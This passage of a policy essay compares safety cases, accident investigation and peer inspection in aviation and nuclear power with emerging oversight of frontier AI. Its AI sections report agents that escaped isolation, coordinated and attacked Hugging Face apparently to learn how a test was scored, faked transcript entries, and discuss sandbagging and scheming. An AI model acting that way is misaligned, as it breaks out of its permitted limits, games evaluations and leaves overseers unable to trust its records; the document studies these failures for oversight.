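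That record was some evidence, but the aircraft had changed. It was older, the RAF had modified it, and since the late 1990s the RAF had been flying it much more intensively. Crews had also seen so many fuel leaks that the leaks no longer alarmed anyone.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described how the RAF's project team had the manufacturer write the Nimrod safety case. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few people there knew that the case existed. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. ONR, which reprints his findings for its inspectors, adds that the complete case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices.

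Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted them to be shorter and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would argue that they had controlled the risks rather than that the aircraft was safe. The armed forces kept the method and the old name. Their manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases, with the Nimrod as its main example.

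Excess paperwork has been harder to get rid of. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides with one simpler guide, after a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents that operators use to run a plant safely. Haddon-Cave had asked for much the same in 2009.

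### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave mainly blamed the way the Nimrod case was written. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, first circulated in 2011) that the task itself is part of the problem. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the finished argument may pick up the same bias.

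Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways in which the system could be dangerous. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps, which the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates well:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a crash, and one hazard is an aircraft that pitches down when it should not.
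2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, commanded the stabiliser and relied on one sensor. The pilots could command the stabiliser too.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to continue it for too long. A nose-down command is unsafe if the nose is not too high, and more so if it keeps repeating.
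4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The sensor might give a false reading, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS might not know how to respond.

STPA suits accidents in which the software works as designed and the danger comes from how parts and people interact. It is easy to apply to the MAX in hindsight, after two crashes. The method doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody still has to argue that it is, and STPA results could be part of the evidence.

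Other safety engineers have accepted some of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reported research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, was more sceptical, and asked in a 2014 thread on the System Safety Mailing List why the company engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA did not suffer from the same bias. Five years later, however, investigators found that Boeing had underestimated the danger of an MCAS failure.

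The British safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and the American computer scientist John Rushby have tried to build doubt into the method. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires whoever writes a case to search for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. The writers record each defeater and either answer it or change the design or the claim. The case is complete only when they can find no remaining doubt serious enough to change the decision.

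Searching for defeaters would have helped with the Nimrod, since anyone doing so would probably have asked what happens when fuel meets a hot pipe. The search can't guarantee a complete list, just as an analyst can't prove that a fault tree is complete. It works better if the people searching aren't responsible for delivering the aircraft on time.

Some researchers propose calculating how confident a reader should be in each claim in a safety case and combining the results. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy answers. According to the paper, proponents usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of testing the technique.

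### A template for AI

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that a case must show that a model is safe enough, not just that its developer followed a standard or used the best available tests. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases one of its research programmes that year, and its staff began writing partial ones.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It borrows from earlier templates for self-driving vehicles by safety engineers including Bloomfield and Heidy Khlaaf, and Bloomfield commented on the draft.

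The argument goes from a broad claim to a test result:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The authors divide this into known kinds of attack and new kinds.
2. For known kinds, the developer lists specific dangers. One is that the model helps someone who is not a technical expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
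3. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for that danger. These are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the hacker has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
4. It sets a pass mark, ideally by measuring how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model.
5. The model scores below the mark, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance.

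Each step depends on an assumption, and the template lists several defeaters. A company in a hurry to release a model might choose tasks that the model is bad at. A hostile government might have better training data than the testers and get the model to perform better than they did. The model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. A year later OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, were measuring how often models schemed against their users, so a case written now would have to take sandbagging seriously.

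Some of the template's reasoning is weaker than its layout suggests. The template lets a developer test only the easiest attacks, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But a model's abilities can be very uneven, so one that is useless to a beginner might still save an expert weeks on one difficult step. For new kinds of attack, the evidence is that the developer will monitor the model and respond quickly. This supports a claim that the developer would limit the damage, but not the template's claim that the risk is absent. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same step for going from evidence to claim without an argument.

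Even so, a critic can find these problems in a few minutes because the authors wrote the argument down. They thought a complete safety case was not feasible for a frontier model and don't claim to have one.

The larger difficulty is that the leading models are now too capable for the argument to work. A company whose agents have carried out a real cyberattack, as OpenAI's did in 2026, can't credibly claim that its models are unable to carry one out. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to show because attackers keep trying new methods.

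### What AI developers publish

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks. With each major model, developers also publish a system card, a long document that reports test results and describes safeguards. System cards contain much of the evidence a safety case would need, but usually much less of the argument that connects a test score to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

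OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% of cases to under 1% in tests designed to provoke it. That is a large improvement, but a safety case would also have to establish how often similar situations arise in real use and what rate of scheming is acceptable. If such situations arose a million times and a model schemed in 0.5% of them, it would scheme 5,000 times.

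Anthropic came closer to a safety case in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or safety measures. The company set out its reasoning step by step, concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and sent the report to METR for outside review. However, the report covered only one kind of risk, and the models were already in use.

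A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a similar report for every model the code covers. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail, which are in effect its defeaters. The developer doesn't have to publish the whole report and, unlike an oil company in the North Sea, doesn't have to wait for the regulator's acceptance before going ahead.

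### Safety engineers on AI practice

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers have borrowed the written safety case without the work that should come before it. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it did nothing dangerous in tests. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are one check among many. An AI developer following the same approach would record from the start which hazards it considered, what it changed in the training data or methods to reduce them, and what risk remained.

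They also disagree with AI researchers who have suggested that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think a model's safety depends more on the people running it as the model becomes more capable and opaque. The Nimrod case supports their view, since the fatal hazard was simple and the organisation missed it.

Parts of the older method may not transfer well to frontier models. The rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable requires weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm would seem infinite. Almost any precaution would then be worth its cost, including never releasing the model, so the rule would no longer help anyone decide. They also expect many quantitative methods to struggle with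 frontier models.

Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to how AI companies use the word "safety". In a 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, she argued that AI developers and allied organisations had replaced established safety methods and terms with vague ones of their own. She wrote that AI developers have largely decided for themselves how much risk to life is acceptable, a decision that society makes in older fields. A safety case can't set that limit, because somebody has to define "safe enough" before a company can argue that its model qualifies.

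Roel Dobbe, a systems engineer at Delft University of Technology, criticised the International AI Safety Report in 2025 for treating safety mainly as a technical property of models. Like Leveson, he thinks accidents come from how software, people and institutions interact. The same model could be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another where staff have no time to check its answers. A developer can't foresee every setting in which a general-purpose model will be used, so some of the safety case would have to come from the hospital.

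Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies should write safety cases. He thinks that having to defend a conclusion makes people reason badly, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about the risks. His objection is close to Leveson's. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of such evidence, gathered throughout development.

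A safety case also has to change when events contradict it. If a review of a British nuclear plant finds a serious safety problem, ONR expects the operator to act immediately, without waiting for the review to finish, and can use its legal powers if the operator doesn't. Goemans and colleagues propose that an AI developer revise its case when a new kind of attack appears and take the model offline if necessary. They acknowledge that this could fail because the developer would have strong incentives to leave the model running.

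## Accident investigation and the reporting of near misses

Engineers often learn that a safety case rests on a wrong assumption only when something breaks. Someone then has to find out what happened, and the company involved usually prefers some explanations to others. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

### How the NTSB investigates

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB sends a team to the site. The agency can take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders and subpoena records and witnesses. Specialists reconstruct the sequence of events from maintenance logs, flight data and interviews, and the staff then draft a report. After a major accident, the board's five members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish within 12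 to 24 months.

The NTSB has only about 400 employees to cover aviation, railways, roads, ships and pipelines, and it looks into at least 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. It therefore borrows experts from the companies involved. As NTSB's *The Party System* describes, the agency can name a manufacturer, an airline or a union as a party to the investigation. The FAA is always a party, by law. Each party supplies engineers or other specialists, who report to the NTSB while they work on the case. Parties may not send lawyers. They check the factual reports for accuracy and can submit their own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

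The NTSB's party process is a practical answer to the tradeoff between knowledge and independence. Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than anyone at the NTSB, so they help to establish the facts, but people with no stake in the answer decide what the facts mean. A party can still influence the analysis by choosing which facts to bring forward. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process, and the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports criticism that the NTSB, with fewer than 100 aviation investigators, has to rely too much on outside help. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about an investigation after a Boeing executive discussed it with reporters.

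The board also has to be independent of the regulator. The NTSB explained in InterPilot (2017), a magazine for airline pilots, that many investigations lead to more recommendations for the regulator than for anyone else. Members serve fixed five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the president's party. By law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weaker than it looks, since President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without publicly giving a reason.

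The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents and leaves legal blame to the courts. Its reports identify mistakes, including those of pilots who died, but according to a presentation on the National Academies website, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit. Witnesses and companies therefore have less reason to treat the investigation as a trial.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It has issued more than 15,500 safety recommendations since 1967, according to Roggow (2025) in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*. By the end of 2008, recipients had accepted about 82% of its recommendations, only slightly above the 80.5% recorded for 1988 in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*. More recent figures are hard to find, and Roggow calls a new count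 overdue.

That is a high rate for advice that nobody has to take, but it counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive new device. Recommendations for expensive devices can take decades to be adopted. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. When the NTSB finished its investigation a year later, it recommended for the 18th time in two decades that aircraft broadcast and receive real-time location reports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. The board's members later told House leaders that a bill written in response to the crash fell short of their recommendations.

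### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

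No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged this from a gauge on a connected tank. The gauge read high, and their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had come on automatically. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and by then the core was badly damaged.

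To investigate the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission of 12 people under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave it the power to subpoena witnesses. Only one member, Thomas Pigford, was a nuclear engineer, though the commission had a technical staff. The others included a state governor, a sociologist, a trade union president and a woman who lived near the plant. The commission's report in October 1979 concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems".

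The commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the operators had made the accident much worse, but also that their training had prepared them for normal running and not for a serious accident. Their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission also found that nearly the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident that the same mistake at a higher power could be very serious. He wanted the company to send operators clear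 instructions, but it never did.

The commission was just as critical of the NRC. It thought the agency was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it neglected those already running and had no good system for learning from their problems. The commission wanted to replace the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more authority. The NRC required better training, more use of simulators, clearer control rooms and an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. It also set up an office, which lasted until the late 1990s, to study reports from operating plants. The utilities founded an industry body to inspect one another's plants.

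Most of these changes would have helped in any accident where operators lost track of what the reactor was doing. If investigators had looked only at the stuck valve or the operators' mistake, the inquiry would have led only to a better valve or to some staff being dismissed.

### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that a rubber O-ring should have sealed. It was much colder that morning than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, demonstrated this at a televised hearing by squeezing a piece of the rubber in a clamp and dropping it into iced water.

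The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended that NASA wait for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman examined how NASA estimated the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the risk as high as about one in 100 per flight, and managers put it as low as one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared this with the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in about 2,900 flights, or one in 24. He thought special care might bring the rate to about one in 100 but saw no basis for the managers' figure. The shuttles eventually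 flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate of about one in 68.

Engineers had seen warning signs in the shuttle's O-rings since its second flight, in 1981, when they found that hot gas had eroded one. The design allowed for no erosion. After one flight on which gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, NASA said the ring had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is the margin left when a part carries its expected load undamaged, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

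The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years studying the records of these decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. When engineers found damage they had not predicted, they analysed it, decided it was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the decision. Somewhat worse damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People inside an organisation find it hard to notice because each decision follows the procedures and looks reasonable compared with the last one.

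Her theory explains the five years before the accident better than it explains the final night, when several engineers did see the danger and lost the argument. It is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Every complicated machine has small defects that engineers rightly learn to live with, and they can't use the theory to identify which ones will kill somebody. It does suggest a useful check, comparing each new defect with the original design rather than with the last flight.

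NASA redesigned the joint and created a new safety office at its headquarters, but later made much the same mistake with foam. Pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, although the design rules required that nothing strike the orbiter. Of the 79 missions with usable pictures, 65 had lost foam. On 16 January 2003 a large piece hit Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. Engineers tried to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and seven more people died.

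The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, brought in Vaughan and devoted a chapter to the parallels with Challenger. It concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check, a problem the Challenger commission had warned about 17 years earlier. During the flight, managers in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The board recommended a separate technical authority, with its own budget, to decide on any exception to the engineering requirements.

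NASA had fixed the part that failed in the 1986 Challenger accident but changed much less about how it made decisions. An investigating body that disbands after its report can do little to change that. The NTSB keeps each recommendation open until the recipient acts or refuses, which usually takes several years.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

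The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to run the programme for the FAA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of something that went wrong, with a name and telephone number.
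2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may call the reporter with questions. If the hazard still exists, they alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it.
3. NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter, with a date stamp as proof of filing. It deletes other details that could identify anyone.
4. An anonymous version can then go into a public database, where airlines and researchers search for patterns.

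The FAA may not use reports made to NASA to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was accidental, the reporter filed within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by them in five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports of those with the names attached. Pilots who make honest mistakes therefore have a selfish reason to report them to NASA.

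NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in all. Some concerned the Boeing 757, whose wake could roll a smaller aircraft flying behind it. The NTSB used these reports in a special study, and in 1994 the FAA increased the distance that controllers must keep between a 757 and the aircraft behind it. The FAA was also responding to the crashes of two small jets behind 757s within a year, which killed 13 people.

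The database can't show how often anything happens. People report what they notice and what might get them into trouble, so a rise in reports of missed altitudes might mean only that the FAA has become stricter about them. The database is more useful for learning that a hazard exists and how it arises, which is roughly what Babcock & Wilcox's engineer had learned from Davis-Besse.

### What AI developers must report

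California's SB 53 gives a large frontier developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury;
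- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, with death or injury as the result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth covers anything like a near miss. The EU's AI Act also mostly concerns harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

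Under similar rules, neither the valve at Davis-Besse nor the eroded O-rings would have counted. AI has had many comparable events in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others carried out a series of hacks in the second half of the year, mostly during testing (Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). In June, one of OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI found out in August and, according to the Australian prime minister, told his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox (Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

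Several proposals in Congress would collect more of this information. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would report the most serious to congressional leaders within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, the bill on independent audits, would also require incident reports. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would replace the reporting rules in SB 53 and similar state laws. The post praises the bill's confidential channel, which is open to the public, but criticizes the bill for not protecting whistleblowers.

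A smaller bill is closer to the pilots' system. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* describes a voluntary national scheme, run by the standards agency NIST, for reporting flaws in AI systems, including unintended failures and accidents. Like NASA, NIST does not regulate the people who would report to it. But pilots had little reason to trust a reporting scheme until it offered them confidentiality and some immunity. An engineer at an AI company who reports her own or a colleague's mistake risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit, so she would probably need similar protection.

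### METR at OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the most serious of the 2026 incidents to receive an outside inquiry. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms of their access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and joined them as a contractor. They had no legal right of access and worked under an agreement with OpenAI.

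| | NTSB after an air crash | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions about 18 days chosen by OpenAI |
| Evidence | Can seize wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses | Could ask OpenAI for data and interviews |
| Time | Usually 12 to 24 months | Six days on site, over about three weeks |
| Company's part in the report | Checks facts and may propose a cause | Could remove any non-public information and suggest edits |

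OpenAI was more helpful than the agreement required. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. After they complained that their set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, it gave them nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

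Even so, the investigators had to rely on OpenAI for their evidence. They could not search its systems themselves or run the model responsible for most of the attack. There was so much text that they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to judge the attackers charitably. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. NTSB investigators can usually trust flight recorder data because aircraft do not falsify their own records.

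The agreed scope was a bigger limitation. The investigators could ask what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or whether its planned repairs would work. The Kemeny Commission would have been similarly limited if it had been allowed to study the operators' actions but not their training, their control room or the NRC. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit wary of new AI regulation, told a House committee on 2 December that the incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the isolated test environments and supervised the runs (Johnson). Under the agreed scope, the investigators could say little about those decisions.

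Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry, because Boeing cannot decline the next investigation. In late July, just before the inquiry began, METR had urged companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

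### A review board for AI

President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB. The board completed three reviews, and in the last it blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to American officials' email. But it could not subpoena anyone or choose its own cases, and it existed only by executive order. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation, and has not replaced them (Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

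On 17 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. Putting the board in law would make it harder to abolish. But it would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks and could have contributed to a failure the board was investigating. The NTSB had the same problem before 1975, when it was part of the Department of Transportation.

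A bill that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced in September would create a board modeled more closely on the NTSB. The board would operate independently of regulators but coordinate with the secretary of commerce. It would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses and study near misses, but would not assign legal fault (Johnson).

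Both bills are in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats promised at the December hearing to investigate AI companies in the new Congress. Some Republicans would rather use existing laws, and Representative Eric Burlison warned that a rule taking two or three years to write might be out of date when it took effect (Johnson). His objection is weaker against an investigating board than against detailed safety rules, because the board would look at whatever had just gone wrong.

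Deciding which incidents to investigate could be a greater difficulty. Markey's board would review attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company that hosts software, and the Australian portal belongs to a foreign government, so the board might not have been able to investigate either incident. The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States, including accidents that damage only a private pilot's own aeroplane.

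## Inspection by peers within an industry

After the Three Mile Island accident, American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979 to find problems in their reactors before they led to an accident. INPO sends its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each company's plants. It has no legal powers and can't close a reactor.

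INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral and the first captain of the Nautilus, the world's first nuclear submarine. He staffed INPO largely with former officers of the nuclear navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme for about three decades, had trained them to know their machines thoroughly, follow written procedures and report their own mistakes. Many utility managers, by contrast, had come from coal plants, where a breakdown cost money but rarely endangered the neighbours. INPO's inspectors knew reactors well and did not work for the owner of the plant they inspected, although the owners as a group paid their salaries.

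### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years:

1. It puts together a team of about 20 people, some from its permanent staff and some on loan from other utilities.
2. The team studies the plant's record of shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses, then spends about two weeks on site. Members watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance jobs and interview people at every level.
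3. They compare what they see with INPO's written objectives, which describe how the best plants work and go well beyond the legal minimum.
4. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in private, and the company replies with a plan for fixing the problems.
5. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and checks at the next visit whether the company did what it promised.

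INPO keeps the report confidential so that employees will speak frankly. NRC staff can read it at the plant, but the public can't. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to give a campaign group INPO's reports on plant incidents, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

At an annual conference, the chief executives attend a closed session where INPO ranks their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive with a bad plant then has to face competitors whose business that plant endangers.

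A bad evaluation can also cost money, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO also manages the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, and the NRC largely accepts that accreditation instead of examining the programmes itself. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in this way delegated some of its authority to INPO. The arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that INPO's inspectors don't report to managers at the company they are judging.

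Some critics thought the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

### Shutdowns and output

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By the 2000s most reactors had none in a given year. The average American capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it produces, rose from 56% in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

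These changes are worth a lot of money. A reactor that can produce a million kilowatts makes 2.8 billion more kilowatt-hours a year at 88% of capacity than at 56%, which at three cents each would bring in $84 million. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. Utilities therefore had good commercial reasons both to take INPO's advice and to improve without it.

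In 1998, MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect on American plants. Camacho reports that in the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when the work was aimed at safety rather than efficiency. A model can show how inspections might produce such gains, but it can't establish what the utilities would have done without INPO. Researchers can't compare members with non-members because every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO.

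The NRC was also tightening its requirements in the same years. From 1999, utilities sold many reactors to companies that had to compete on price, and a few large operators bought most of them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a rise of about 10% in operating performance. INPO's inspections can't explain that difference, because they covered both the plants that changed hands and those that didn't.

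Most of the fall in scrams happened in the 1980s, while about two-thirds of the rise in output came in the 1990s. The timing suggests that INPO is more likely to have contributed to the fall in scrams than to the rise in output. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melt. If the rate had stayed at one core melt per 450 reactor-years, roughly what the record suggested just after Three Mile Island, there would have been about nine more. Either the plants became much safer, that accident was unusually bad luck, or both.

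### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games in the control room. INPO had criticised the company's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown it reviewed the company's recovery plan and concluded that the trouble started with senior managers. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the chairman of Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter saying that the company's approach to running reactors had not fundamentally changed. Within months the chairman and the president of the company had left. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

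INPO could be unusually blunt about executives. The NRC had long preferred to regulate equipment and leave management to the companies' owners, so it was in a weaker position to demand a new chairman. But Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO until the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

INPO failed more plainly at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

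The corrosion had probably been going on for at least four years, long enough for two INPO evaluations. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant found it. In late 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to make the company shut down the reactor and look for cracks by the end of the year, but the agency let the reactor run until February.

Employees at Davis-Besse had become used to seeing deposits of acid on the lid, which they blamed on less serious leaks above it, much as NASA had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings. Visiting engineers may be poor at noticing such deposits if they have seen similar ones at their own plants. INPO later published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which an industry advisory group wrote with INPO's staff. This was a sensible response, but it again relied on the industry's own people to recognise its bad habits.

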